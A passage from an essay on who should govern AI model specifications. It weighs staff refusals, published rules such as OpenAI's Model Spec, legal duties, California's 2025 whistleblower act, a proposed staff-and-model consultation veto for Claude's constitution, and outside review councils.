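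The distinction becomes less clear as the refusal gets larger. If 700 of 770 employees decline to work, they have in effect overruled the board, whatever each of them intended. A model that refuses a request refuses it in every conversation where it comes up, so one rule written by a small team can have the effect of a law. An employee who refuses to remove a rule is also in a different position from one who secretly inserted it. The objection about mandates therefore has more force against specification staff than against most people who act on conscience, and those staff need a reply to it.

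One reply is to publish the reasons. OpenAI presents the Model Spec as a tool for accountability that lets people tell whether a strange answer is a mistake or intended. James asked his judges for something similar when he said that men with logic and common sense should be able to follow their reasons. Publication makes it riskier for a company to change the rules silently, as xAI's users showed. But although the public can see a decision, it still has no part in making it. A published rule can also leave a great deal open. Readers can tell that a model broke a flat prohibition, but when the model is supposed to weigh several considerations, they can't always tell what it should have done.

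Legal duties would go further, because a legislature would have made them. If the law forbade anyone to build a hidden loyalty into a model, an employee who refused to do so would be obeying the public's rule rather than her own. She would be more like a judge citing the Statute of Northampton than one citing artificial reason. The duty would have to be fairly narrow, because a law that only required staff to serve the public interest would leave them to decide the hard questions.

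Such a duty is of little use to someone whose employer can dismiss her as freely as James dismissed Coke. California took a small step towards protecting employees in 2025 with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which forbids large AI developers to punish certain safety staff for reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. The act does not entitle those staff to block a decision, and it gives little help to an employee who objects to a political slant in a model's answers, because such a slant is not a catastrophic danger.

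*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, suggests a modest form of staff veto. Anthropic would promise to consult Askell, a philosopher on its staff, and the latest version of its model Claude Opus before any change to the constitution, and to announce publicly if it overrode either of them. The leadership would keep the final decision but could no longer overrule Askell quietly. The weakness is that Askell works for Anthropic and Anthropic trains Claude, so a leadership that disliked their answers could eventually replace Askell or retrain Claude.

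Outside review would avoid that problem. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council but leaves its form to further discussion. A research agenda published by Lawfare on involving people beyond the companies' employees warns that biased people or political interests could capture such a process. The risk is hard to avoid, because the more a specification matters, the more a government or a wealthy interest gains from choosing the reviewers.

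A council could give advice without any special authority, but it would need a mandate from a legislature to stop a company from changing its model. In the United States, a council with that power would probably face the First Amendment problem that McMullan and Frazier describe. American lawmakers may therefore find it easier to protect employees who object to a change than to decide what the document should contain.
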